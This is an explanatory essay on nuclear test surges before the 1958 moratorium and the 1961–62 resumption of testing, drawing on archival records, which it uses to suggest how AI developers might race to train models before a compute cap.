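# Nuclear test surges before test bans, and what they suggest about racing before an AI compute cap

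## Why would a coming ban make anyone test more?

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device outside war to learn something from it. States carried out more than 2,000 in the five decades before 1996, when a treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature. They have tested on only ten occasions since, according to the CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for that treaty to take effect. Efforts to stop or limit testing go back to the 1950s, and some governments tested faster in the months or years before a limit was due to start. *United States Nuclear Tests* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2015) lists 32 U.S. tests in 1957, 77 in 1958 and, once a halt had begun, none in 1959 or 1960. A test surge is a rise in testing above the earlier rate shortly before a ban or limit is expected to start.

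### What a laboratory learns from a test

Most tests are steps in the design of a weapon. *United States Nuclear Tests* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) puts the share at 75 to 80 percent of American tests in a given year. A new warhead needed about six tests before it could enter the stockpile, and the warhead for the MX missile needed ten. Early tests check whether the physical idea works, sometimes by firing only the first stage of the device at low power. Late tests prove the yield of the finished design, which is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions). The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons.

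The remaining tests had narrower purposes. In a safety experiment, the laboratory sets off the chemical explosive inside a device to confirm that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. In a weapons effects test, the military exposes its hardware, from missile parts to radios, to the blast, heat and radiation. Two or three American tests a year were for basic physics. Laboratories also occasionally fired an older warhead to see whether it still worked, but Norris and Cochran count only eight tests since 1970, out of some 300, that served to correct defects in weapons already in the stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* notes that governments have also tested to demonstrate that they have the weapon.

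The early American tests were mostly in the open air. Crews dropped devices from aircraft, hung them from balloons, or set them on towers and barges. These tests spread radioactive fallout, which became a public issue around the world after the 15-megaton Bravo test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. Underground tests keep most of the radioactive material below the surface, but they can still contaminate the surrounding soil and water (Takshashila Institution, *Testing in the 21st Century*, 2025).

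Underground tests are also slow and expensive. Norris and Cochran put preparation time at about a year for a test in a vertical shaft and 18 months for one in a tunnel. For a shaft test, engineers choose a site and drill a hole hundreds or thousands of feet deep, then spend months building and wiring a canister full of instruments. The nuclear device arrives about three weeks before the test. When it explodes, the sensors send their readings up the cables in a fraction of a millisecond, before the blast destroys the instruments. Some days later, a crew drills down to collect samples of the debris. In the 1980s, a shaft test cost roughly $30 to $40 million and a tunnel test $50 to $90 million.

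### Four kinds of limit

A moratorium is a declared halt that no treaty makes binding and that a state can end at will. A partial ban closes some environments to testing and leaves others open. A yield limit allows tests up to a certain size, and a full ban allows none. The record has an example of each:

- 1958, a moratorium. On 22 August President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the American halt began on 31 October. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks.
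- 1963, a partial ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT), signed on 5 August and in force from 10 October, bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Testing did not slow down afterwards; as the Union of Concerned Scientists observes, it moved underground.
- 1974 and 1976, a yield limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), signed on 3 July 1974, limits American and Soviet underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. It entered into force only in 1990, but the Federation of American Scientists records that both states announced in 1976 that they would keep to the limit in the meantime.
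- 1996, a full ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September. It is still not in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, among them the United States, Russia and China.

The notice period is the time between the announcement of a limit and the date it takes effect. It was ten weeks in 1958. For the yield limit it was almost 21 months, which is long enough to plan and prepare a shaft test from scratch.

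### The incentive, step by step

A test that a laboratory expects to carry out in the next few years would be useful now, but it may well be more useful later, when the designers have studied the results of earlier tests and can ask a better question. As long as testing stays legal, they lose little by waiting. A ban removes the option to wait, so a test that was worth doing eventually becomes worth doing before the deadline, even in a cruder form.

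A little algebra shows where the balance tips. Let *V* be the value of the test to the state if it goes ahead now, *W* the extra value that waiting would add, and *p* the probability that the ban arrives and then holds. Let *C* be the extra cost of hurrying, including the political cost. Testing early is worth *V* − *C*. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)(*V* + *W*), because the later test happens only if the ban fails. The state hurries when

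*V* − *C* > (1 − *p*)(*V* + *W*).

With the invented values *V* = 10, *W* = 3 and *C* = 2, this holds once *p* exceeds about 38 percent, so a government can have reason to hurry even if it thinks the ban will probably fail. If *C* rises to 6, *p* has to exceed about 69 percent. The formula also suggests that, other things equal, a moratorium should give a government less reason to hurry than a treaty, because a halt that anyone can end at will preserves some of the option to test later.

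The tests discussed so far are brought-forward tests. The laboratory would have run them anyway, and the deadline only makes it run them sooner. A coming ban can also lead to additional tests, which would not have happened without it. For example, while testing is legal, the laboratory can leave an old type of warhead in the stockpile alone and fire one only if a fault turns up, which is rare. When a ban is about to remove that option, the laboratory may want to fire one now to check that it still works.

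Suppose a laboratory plans eight tests a year for three years. At the start of the first year, its government announces a ban that will begin in twelve months. The laboratory carries out the eight tests planned for that year, moves up five from the later years, and adds two tests of old warheads that it would not otherwise have done.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
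| Ban starts in year 2 and holds | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Ban starts in year 2 and collapses after a year | 15 | 0 | 11 | 26 |

In the first year, the laboratory runs seven more tests than usual, five brought forward and two additional. If the ban holds, it still prevents eleven planned tests. If it collapses, the laboratory catches up on those eleven in a burst, known as a rebound, and ends with more tests than if nobody had proposed a ban. An outside observer who sees only the 15 tests cannot tell which were brought forward and which were additional.

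### What holds a surge back

A laboratory that wants to test before a ban may not be able to, because it needs a site, finished devices and trained crews. If preparation takes a year and the notice period is ten weeks, it can fire only devices whose tests are already well advanced in preparation. (The one-year figure applies to the heavily instrumented shaft tests of later decades, not to the 1950s, since a device dropped from an aircraft needs no shaft.) A longer notice period eases this limit, but the tests in a series also build on one another. Designers who need the result of the first test to plan the second would learn less if they fired the whole series in the same week.

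Planners can expect a ban before it is announced, in which case the formal notice period understates how much time they had. Norris and Cochran attribute the American total for 1962, the highest of any year, to an expected halt in atmospheric testing, although the treaty that brought it came only in August 1963. Another possible explanation is that the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961.

Some laboratories also have less to lose from a ban because they can replace some test explosions with calculation. Norris and Cochran compare two warheads. The designers of the first used a Control Data 6600, a leading computer of the 1960s, and needed 23 tests. The designers of the later one used its successor, the 7600, and needed six.

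A surge of tests before a ban can also hurt a government politically. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes Eisenhower's complaint to his National Security Council in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He saw a moratorium as a way to improve the country's image, and a government that wants this from a ban loses some of the benefit if it tests heavily just beforehand. A burst of tests during negotiations may also convince the other side that the offer is not sincere, which puts the ban itself at risk.

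### The rival's side

A ban freezes the positions of the states that join it, so each cares how it compares with the others on the last day before the ban. In the 1950s, according to Burr and Montford, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, and senior Pentagon officials agreed that testing was necessary to keep the United States ahead of the Soviet Union. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority "only through an energetic test program in all environments".

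Two states that think this way can push each other into a surge that neither wants. Suppose a burst of extra tests gains a state three points over a rival that holds still, the rival loses three, and the testing state loses one point in money and reputation. If the rival holds still, hurrying brings a net gain of two points. If the rival hurries, holding still loses three points, while hurrying too loses only one. Hurrying is better in both cases, so both states hurry, and each ends one point worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. But if testing lost a state four points in money and reputation instead of one, holding still would be better whatever the rival did, and neither state would race.

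Fear of the other side's tests can also drive testing when no ban is coming. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, warned in 2026 that any return to testing could trigger reciprocal tests (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times).

### From test bans to compute caps

The same reasoning may apply to artificial intelligence. An AI model is produced by a training run, a long computation in which many chips process data and gradually adjust the model's internal settings. The size of a run, usually called its "compute", is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens this total to the distance a car has travelled, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010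 and May 2024. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that developers may use to train a model, or for AI development as a whole.

A cap with a known starting date would put AI developers in something like the position of the weapons laboratory. A large training run is expensive, developers can estimate its compute before they start, and the finished model outlasts the deadline, much as a proven warhead design stays proven. Competitors can make the same calculation. Existing rules offer little direct evidence of what developers would do, because laws such as the European Union's AI Act use a training-compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny and leave developers free to train larger models afterwards. Test bans came with dates, and there are yearly counts of the tests states carried out before them. The comparison is weakest after the deadline, because a law can forbid the use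 of a model, but a test ban cannot take back what a laboratory has learned. How much a developer gains by finishing early therefore depends a good deal on grandfathering, the rule that lets models trained before a cap stay in use even if they exceed it.

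## What did the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain do before the 1958 moratorium?

In 1958 three countries had nuclear weapons, and all three tested them in the ten weeks before the first joint halt began on 31 October. The United States carried out 77 tests that year: 35 in the Pacific (Operation Hardtack I), three high above the South Atlantic (Operation Argus), 37 in Nevada (Operation Hardtack II) and two small ones before any of these series began. Britain carried out a series of four called Grapple Z. The Soviet Union stopped testing in March, resumed on 30 September and continued until 3 November, three days after the American deadline.

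| Series | Dates in 1958 | Tests | Largest explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardtack I (United States) | 28 April to 18 August | 35 | 8.9 megatons |
| Grapple Z (Britain) | 22 August to 23 September | 4 | about 1 megaton |
| Argus (United States) | 27 August to 6 September | 3 | 1 to 2 kilotons |
| Hardtack II (United States) | 12 September to 30 October | 37 | 22 kilotons |
| Soviet autumn series | 30 September to 3 November | about 20 | about 3 megatons |

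President Eisenhower announced the halt on 22 August, 70 days before it was due to begin. Hardtack I had ended four days earlier, so the announcement cannot explain that test series. But American officials had expected a halt well before he announced it, and their plans for 1958 reflect that.

### Planning for a last chance

In August 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission told Eisenhower that it expected to conduct 25 tests in the Pacific the following spring. He approved the series a week later and, according to the commission's *Draft Letter to the President*, told it to hold the number to the minimum that defence required, but the number went up. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Hardtack II* links the size of the 1958 programme to the prospect of a halt, reporting that as a moratorium became more likely in late 1957, the commission and its two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore,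 asked for an unprecedented number of tests for the coming year. General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department argued during the planning that the 1958 series, Hardtack, might be the last opportunity for large-scale testing.

According to the historian Roger Meade's *Hardtack I* (2022), the commission's military division believed that a halt to testing, particularly one with no end date, could seriously impede technical progress. Eisenhower reluctantly allowed 35 tests, and officials hoped they would provide enough data for the laboratories to keep developing weapons afterwards.

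The commission settled most of the programme on 22 January 1958. It approved the revised Pacific series, about four underground tests in Nevada in the autumn, called Operation Millrace, and about ten safety tests there during the year (McCool, 1958, *Commission Decision on AEC 952/28*). Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, was uneasy about the number of weapons on the Pacific list and reminded his colleagues that Eisenhower had asked them to remove some.

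Meanwhile, a panel of Eisenhower's advisers was studying a possible halt to testing. Led by the physicist Hans Bethe and including members from both weapons laboratories, it reported to the president's science adviser, James Killian, on 27 March. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the panel considered only whether monitors could detect tests and what each side would lose technically by giving them up.

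### The Soviet halt of 31 March

Four days after Bethe's panel reported, the Supreme Soviet decreed that the Soviet Union, which had just finished a dense series of tests, would stop testing unilaterally. On 22 March the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it had detected a Soviet test, the sixth in nine days by the count in Press' *Atom Tests by Soviet* (1958), a New Zealand newspaper report. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Test Ban Talks* (1958) that the halt also came after the United States and Britain had published their testing schedules for the spring and summer.

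The Soviet Union gave up little by halting when it did, because its designers had new results to study. Western governments had to either cancel test series they had spent months preparing or keep testing while the Soviet Union did not. The March tests may have been a small surge, since only Soviet leaders knew when their halt would begin.

The decree also left the Soviet Union able to resume testing. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *End of Nuclear Tests*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Eisenhower in early April that the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test again if the other powers refused to stop.

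### Hardtack I, April to August

The United States went ahead with Hardtack I, which began four weeks after the Soviet halt. In the first test, a balloon carried a 1.7-kiloton device to 86,000 feet over the Pacific. Eleven more tests followed in May, ten in June, nine in July and four in August. Crews set off most devices on barges at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Yields ranged from 20 tons to 8.9 megatons, and two devices produced no nuclear yield.

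Meade lists three purposes for the series. Most tests were for developing weapons, and those in the Pacific were largely of complete hydrogen bombs, which were too powerful to test in Nevada. Two were underwater explosions to measure the effects on ships. The opening balloon test and two 3.8-megaton rocket shots, at heights of 43 and 77 kilometres, provided data for missile defence.

Public anger about fallout also shaped the series. The laboratories planned "clean" versions of six devices, designed to release less radioactive material. The government invited the United Nations to send observers to one of these tests and analyse the debris. It later cancelled that test. Few countries were interested, and Los Alamos and the Defense Department objected that the debris would reveal American secrets.

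The test programme kept growing during Hardtack I. The *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, which John McCone sent to Eisenhower in late August after succeeding Strauss as chairman in July, describes the sequence. On 13 June Eisenhower approved additional Pacific shots, as well as the autumn series in Nevada. The same day General Alfred Starbird, the head of the commission's military division, asked the laboratories to consider finishing the Nevada series by November. He told them to assume that they could take any necessary short cuts and that money was no limit.

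The government still treated the Nevada tests as optional. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles approved them on 17 June but did not want them to prevent the United States from agreeing to a halt once the Pacific series was over. Strauss replied that the commission could cancel the tests without much embarrassment or waste, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958).

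Three weeks later, on 10 July, Eisenhower told Dulles that a political decision on testing was probably near. According to Greene's note of their talk, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958), he was inclined to tell the commission to "tack on" to Hardtack any further tests that it and the Defense Department really needed. Eisenhower was therefore preparing to lose the option of testing later, six weeks before the public announcement, and planners inside the government had a good deal more than 70 days' notice.

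### The announcement of 22 August

The political decision depended on whether a halt could be checked. Scientists from eight countries, the Soviet Union among them, met in Geneva in July and August to work this out. They concluded, as Burr and Montford recount, that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. (Of the 37 devices that the United States went on to fire in Nevada that autumn, 29 yielded less than one kiloton.)

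American officials disagreed about what should follow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a halt, McCone favoured a limited moratorium, and the State Department wanted to go further. Herter sent Killian the department's reasons and asked for his view (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter*). At a White House meeting just before the announcement, officials also considered a shorter halt of nine months. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the drawback that the United States would appear to be stopping only until it was ready for another series in mid-1959.

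Britain was also reluctant, but because it had far less test data than the United States and stood to lose more from a halt. American data could replace some of the tests Britain would have to give up. Another set of records in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament* lists messages in which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan sought assurances about receiving American nuclear information and urged Eisenhower to postpone the statement. Strauss assured Eisenhower that the United States could provide what Macmillan wanted, and Macmillan agreed.

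The experts finished their report on 21 August, and Eisenhower made his announcement the next day. He tied the halt to test ban negotiations, which were to open on the day it began (Ogle 1985, *After the Test Moratorium 1958-1961*).

### What the United States added in 70 days

On the day of the announcement, McCone told Eisenhower which tests the commission could still carry out by 31 October, and the two men discussed the matter again on 27 August. McCone then wrote to Eisenhower that the commission and the Defense Department had reviewed their needs "in light of the anticipated test suspension" and proposed nine nuclear tests in Nevada, six of them from the existing autumn plan. They also wanted up to seven safety tests. Eisenhower approved the request on 29 August.

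He did not approve the Defense Department's request for one more high-yield test at Enewetak, of a warhead for an intercontinental missile, and it was taken off the list in the discussion of 27 August. The remaining tests were of small devices in Nevada. McCone said his staff would review the list again over the following week in case other small tests should be added.

*Operation Hardtack II* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982), the Defense Nuclear Agency's official account, traces the series from its origins in Millrace. The accelerated plan included 32 tests, and the commission added six more during the series.

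| Stage | Weapons tests | Safety tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission decision, 22 January | about 4 | about 10 | about 14 |
| McCone's request, late August | 9 | up to 7 | up to 16 |
| Accelerated plan | | | 32 |
| Final schedule | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Carried out by 30 October | 19 | 18 | 37 |

Of the 38 devices on Hardtack II's final schedule, 14 came from Millrace and 24, nearly two-thirds, were added after Eisenhower announced the halt. In his letter, McCone directly linked at least the first additions to the halt. The timing and the letter together are unusually good evidence that a deadline produced tests.

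It is harder to say what would have happened to those 24 tests without a deadline. The laboratories were already developing most of the warheads, so the deadline probably just brought many of the tests forward. Others may have been additional, such as variants that a designer with another year of testing ahead would have skipped. The prospect of a ban also influenced the 14 inherited tests, because the commission already thought a halt likely when it asked for them. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the American burst of 1958 partly to the approaching moratorium and partly to an arms race that was accelerating anyway.

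Preparation time limited what the laboratories could do with the notice. In mid-August Starbird considered moving some Millrace devices into the Pacific series, but they would not be ready until October. The Nevada series began on 12 September, with eight tests by the end of the month and the other 29 in October. Crews fired four devices on 22 October and, by Greenwich time, four more on 30 October.

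### What the Nevada tests were for

Most of the series dealt with the accident risk of new "sealed-pit" primaries. A primary is the small fission bomb that sets off the rest of a hydrogen bomb. In the sealed-pit design, the nuclear material sat permanently inside its shell of chemical explosive. This made a weapon quicker to use, but a fire or a dropped bomb could set off the explosive with the nuclear material already in place.

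The safety tests checked for this danger. In a one-point test, the laboratory detonated the explosive at a single point, as an accident might. According to Ponton and colleagues, the device was meant to yield less than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The same device also had to reach its full yield when crews fired it properly. Primaries that worked were often unsafe, and changes that made them safer often made them fail.

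Los Alamos's primary for a warhead called the XW-54 shows how this went. (An X marks a weapon still in development.) Nuclear Weapon Archive identifies at least ten tests of it:

- On 12 September a one-point test gave 38 tons, far too much. Repeats on 17 and 21 September reduced this to 15 tons and then 1.5 tons, which was still unsafe.
- On 29 September the laboratory tried for full yield. It predicted 9 to 15 kilotons and got 2. A second attempt on 13 October gave 1.4.
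- On 22 October the device finally worked, with a yield of 6 kilotons.
- Two more one-point tests followed on 24 and 27 October. Both failed, and the second still gave 0.6 tons, hundreds of times the four-pound goal.

After six weeks, Los Alamos had shown that the primary could reach full yield, but no version had passed a one-point test. The designers had only five days to learn from the first safety test before the second, and four days to learn from the second before the third.

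Livermore did better with the XW-47, the warhead for the Navy's new Polaris submarine missile. It tried more than one primary. One version failed a safety test in mid-October and then fizzled on 22 October, producing 115 tons instead of the expected 5 to 10 kilotons. A similar device passed a safety test later that day, and another produced 4.9 kilotons on 26 October. On 30 October an alternative primary, tested inside a mock-up of the complete weapon, produced 22 kilotons; the prediction was 20. In the last test of the series, a one-point test, the original primary produced about 0.2 tons. That was about a hundred times the four-pound goal, yet the design was declared safe, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive.

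Livermore also tested an artillery shell, a small warhead for shooting down missiles and a 16-kilogram device for the Davy Crockett, a weapon that a few soldiers could carry. In two low-yield tests, crews also studied the effects of such weapons by putting instruments, pigs and mice in foxholes and armoured vehicles near the explosion. The device in the first of these two tests yielded 1.2 tons instead of the predicted 20 to 50.

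Several of the designs reached the arsenal. The W47 went to sea on Polaris submarines in 1960, and the W54 and the W48 artillery shell entered service in the next few years. The XW-42, which had one safety test in September, never entered service. The main military product of the rush was therefore small warheads and primaries that were already close to deployment. One would expect a laboratory with ten weeks to concentrate on such designs.

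### Haste, containment and fallout

Hardtack II had many failures. Nuclear Weapon Archive classes seven of the 19 weapons tests as fizzles and lists five others with yields lower than predicted, though it counts one of those five as a success. Haste probably contributed, but the conflict between safety and yield would have caused failures even without the rush.

Some safety tests also had larger yields than predicted. Livermore expected at most 10 tons from Neptune, which crews fired in a tunnel on 14 October, but it yielded 115 tons. A Los Alamos device hanging from a balloon yielded 77 tons, when the upper prediction was 40.

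The first underground nuclear test had taken place only the year before, and one official aim of Hardtack II was to improve containment. For six of the safety tests, crews lowered the device down a shaft and left the hole open. People at the site called these tests "roman candles" because glowing gas shot out of the top. Most of the radioactive material stayed in the shaft, but some escaped. The 22-kiloton test on 30 October, 987 feet underground in a tunnel, also leaked, producing a cloud that rose 7,700 feet above the ground and drifted southwest.

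Fallout was nevertheless much lower than in 1957, mainly because the explosions were smaller. All 37 together yielded 45.8 kilotons, whereas a single above-ground test in 1957 had yielded 74. The series released about 5 percent as much radioactive iodine as the previous Nevada series, and Nuclear Weapon Archive, using figures from the National Cancer Institute, puts the odds at about 20 to 1 against even one extra cancer among civilians. Ponton and colleagues found that nine participants at the site had recorded exposures above their limit of 3 rem per quarter.

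Crews fired most devices within a day or two of the planned date, and none was more than five days late. But the last shot, a Polaris test called Adams, could not be postponed. The device hung armed under its balloon while crews waited for better weather, because in the wrong conditions the blast wave could have damaged nearby towns. Shortly after midnight they lowered and disarmed it. Ponton and colleagues attribute the decision to the danger to Indian Springs, a town close to the site. Starbird gave the commissioners a somewhat different explanation on 31 October. He said that conditions had looked safe by late evening, but that he had cancelled the test because of how it would look politically at such a late hour. The commissioners agreed with him, although the test mattered to the Polaris programme.

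### Argus and Grapple Z

The three Argus tests fell within the notice period, but the announcement did not cause them, because the Navy was already preparing the operation before 22 August. A ship in the South Atlantic launched rockets carrying small warheads to explode far above the atmosphere, and scientists measured whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap the electrons released by the explosions. Trapped electrons might interfere with radio, radar or incoming missiles. The government kept the tests secret at the time.

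Britain's Grapple Z series began on the day Eisenhower and Macmillan made their announcements, so it too must have been in preparation well before. At Christmas Island in the Pacific, Britain exploded two devices of about 25 kilotons hung from balloons and two of roughly a megaton dropped from bombers. British designers wanted lighter hydrogen bombs, with triggers that would still work after exposure to radiation from another nuclear explosion. The series ended on 23 September, more than five weeks before the deadline, and the British, unlike the Americans, did not use the remaining time for more tests.

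### Why the Soviet Union started again

Khrushchev answered Eisenhower's offer at the end of August in an interview with *Pravda*, which Arkadev (1958) passed to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. He accepted 31 October as the date for talks but rejected a one-year halt as meaningless, because a year was "precisely the time required" to prepare the next series of tests. Participants in the White House meeting had seen the same weakness in a nine-month halt. Khrushchev also complained that the United States had carried out more than 30 explosions since the Soviet Union stopped testing, and that Britain had begun a new series on the day it offered to negotiate. He said these acts released the Soviet Union from its own halt.

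The Soviet Union resumed testing a month later, on 30 September, mostly at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya. Its devices were on average far larger than the American ones in Nevada, and several exceeded a megaton.

The Soviet government officially justified its tests in a statement to the United Nations (Sobolev, 1958, *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*). It accused the Western powers of seeking military superiority by proposing a pause straight after "a hasty series of tests, the most intense yet held". The Soviet Union therefore claimed the right to match every American and British explosion since 31 March with one of its own. It said it would stop at once if the West agreed to a permanent ban, even though it had carried out fewer tests.

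The complaint had a factual basis. The statement put the number of American explosions since March at about fifty, but the true figure was 75, and Britain had added five. However, the Soviet Union did not follow its stated rule of one-for-one matching. It stopped after about 20 tests, when the rule would have allowed about 80. It is also unclear whether Western testing caused the resumption. Soviet designers faced a possible ban too, and by autumn they had had six months to study the results of their March series, so they may have wanted to test anyway. The American surge at least gave Khrushchev a public reason to resume.

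The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The Soviet Union tested again on 1 and 3 November. Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, called this a flagrant breach of faith in his later account of the talks, *Statement by the Prime Minister*. Soviet leaders had never accepted the one-year halt, so they had broken no promise, but they had ignored a United Nations resolution urging the negotiating powers not to test during the talks. On 7 November Eisenhower declared that the Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but he kept the American halt in place. Neither side tested again until the Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961.

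## Was the 1961–62 wave a race before a ban or the result of a broken one?

The moratorium that began in November 1958 lasted 34 months. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961, and by the end of 1962 it and the United States had carried out more than 200 tests, including the largest ever. This wave could have been a race before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned atmospheric testing in 1963, or a rebound from the long halt, and the two would look much the same from outside. Judging by the documents, the 1961 tests appear to have been a rebound set off by the Berlin crisis. The later tests of 1962 are harder to classify, because by then both governments were discussing a date for stopping.

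### How the moratorium lapsed

Eisenhower had offered to stop testing for one year. On 29 December 1959 he announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give public notice first. Khrushchev replied on 3 January 1960 that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western nations did, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. After that, the moratorium consisted of two separate promises, and either government could drop its own at any time.

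France had not promised to stop testing, and it exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Since France was a Western nation, its tests arguably released Khrushchev from his pledge, but he waited more than a year and a half after the first one to resume testing.

Meanwhile the Geneva talks stalled over how to check a ban. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets wanted what amounted to a veto over the visits. According to Burr and Montford's overview for the National Security Archive (2003), by the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a treaty banning all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. They left the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium to a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union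 shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal at the summit disappeared.

President Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, kept the Geneva talks going, but his government was divided. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to test again. A panel of experts under James Fisk recommended resuming tests if the talks did not make timely progress, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian (*Summary of Print Volume VII*).

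The Soviet leadership acted first. Khrushchev wanted to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in Berlin. On 5 July 1961 he told Chen Yi, China's deputy premier, that the party Presidium had decided to test and that the scientists would probably be ready in six to eight weeks. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961), he calls the tests "a good means of pressure on the West" in the struggle over Germany. He also justified them on technical grounds, saying they would yield a bomb 50 percent more powerful for the same weight, or a lighter one that a missile could carry thousands of kilometres further. He planned to announce the tests beforehand and blame the imperialists.

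Moscow Radio broadcast the announcement on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. American intelligence had picked it up in advance, and the White House replied about two hours later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. Khrushchev rejected it on 9 September, little more than a week into his new test series.

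### Readiness during the halt

Khrushchev's estimate to Chen Yi was accurate, as the first test came 58 days after their conversation. The Soviet Union could move this fast partly because it had kept building test facilities during the moratorium. Between November 1958 and August 1961, it created a large new test area on Novaya Zemlya for atmospheric explosions of up to about 100 megatons (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005, *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*). In 1960, crews also began digging tunnels there for underground tests.

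American officials saw this as proof of bad faith. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were negotiating. It had, but building a test area does not show that anyone had decided to use it. A government that distrusts a voluntary halt has good reason to stay ready in case the other side ends it first. The earliest firm evidence of a decision is still Khrushchev's remark of 5 July.

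The United States had let its ability to test nuclear weapons decline. In the foreword to Ogle's history of the return to testing, the physicist John Foster writes that the country dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in both Nevada and the Pacific. From June 1960 until early 1961, the Nevada site had no budget for test readiness, only for research on detecting underground explosions. In January 1961, General Starbird asked the site's managers to plan for about six of the most important tests at three to six months' notice. He stressed that nobody should get the impression that testing was about to resume.

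American planning picked up in the summer, when McNamara, the defence secretary, urged that preparations begin. In late July McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, drew up a plan under which the president might quietly authorise stand-by preparations for tests "not earlier than 1962" (Bundy (1961), in *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Bundy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a stand-by plan on 8 August, according to a list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*. The Soviet government claimed in its announcement that the United States was on the threshold of testing underground. American officials were thinking about it, but the Presidium had made its decision before Bundy drew up his July plan or made his August request.

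Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after the third Soviet explosion, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September. The Atomic Energy Commission could act quickly because it had some small underground devices ready. White House staff worried that these would look feeble beside the Soviet tests, according to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021). Testing in the Pacific did not restart until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing.

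Some of that delay was diplomatic rather than technical. Kennedy wanted to test at Christmas Island, which Britain controlled, and Macmillan first asked for a clearer account of what the tests were for. Macmillan did not think the West had to respond in kind, and he wanted any announcement to come with a new disarmament initiative. Kennedy did not announce his decision to go ahead until 2 March 1962.

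### The tests of 1961 and 1962

| Series | Dates | Tests | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 1961 | 1 September to early November 1961 | 45 by the American count at the time | 86.2 megatons at Novaya Zemlya |
| Nougat (United States) | September 1961 to June 1962 | about 45 | under 1 megaton |
| Dominic (United States) | 25 April to 4 November 1962 | more than 30 | about 40 megatons |
| Soviet, 1962 | August to December 1962 | 35 in the atmosphere at Novaya Zemlya | 132.7 megatons at Novaya Zemlya |

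The Soviet rows omit smaller tests in Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Russian figures published in the 1990s list 59 Soviet tests in 1961 and 79 in 1962. But Novaya Zemlya accounted for nearly all the explosive power. Its atmospheric tests in those two years totaled about 219 megatons, more than the 180 megatons that Norris and Cochran estimate for all American tests from 1945 to 1992 combined.

One bomb accounted for more than a fifth of that. On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his weapons designers that testing would resume, and someone at the meeting proposed a 100-megaton bomb. The designers had less than four months to produce it. They reused an enormous casing left over from a 1956 project and combined it with a more efficient way of setting off the fusion stage, which the Soviet Union had first tested in February 1958. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who ran the project, was still changing the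 design days before the test, after a colleague calculated that it would fail.

Sakharov also replaced the uranium in the outer part of the bomb with lead, which halved the yield and removed most of the fallout. A bomber dropped it over Novaya Zemlya on 30 October. The official yield is 50 megatons, though Khalturin and colleagues think the 58-megaton figure in early Russian publications is more reliable. The explosion destroyed every building in a settlement 55 kilometres away and broke some windows 900 kilometres away.

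Nougat, the first American series, consisted of small explosions, mostly underground in Nevada. Dominic, in the Pacific, was more like the Soviet series. It included new bomb designs and the first firing of a missile with a live nuclear warhead. The missile was a Polaris, and bad weather and the deadline had prevented that weapon's last planned test in 1958.

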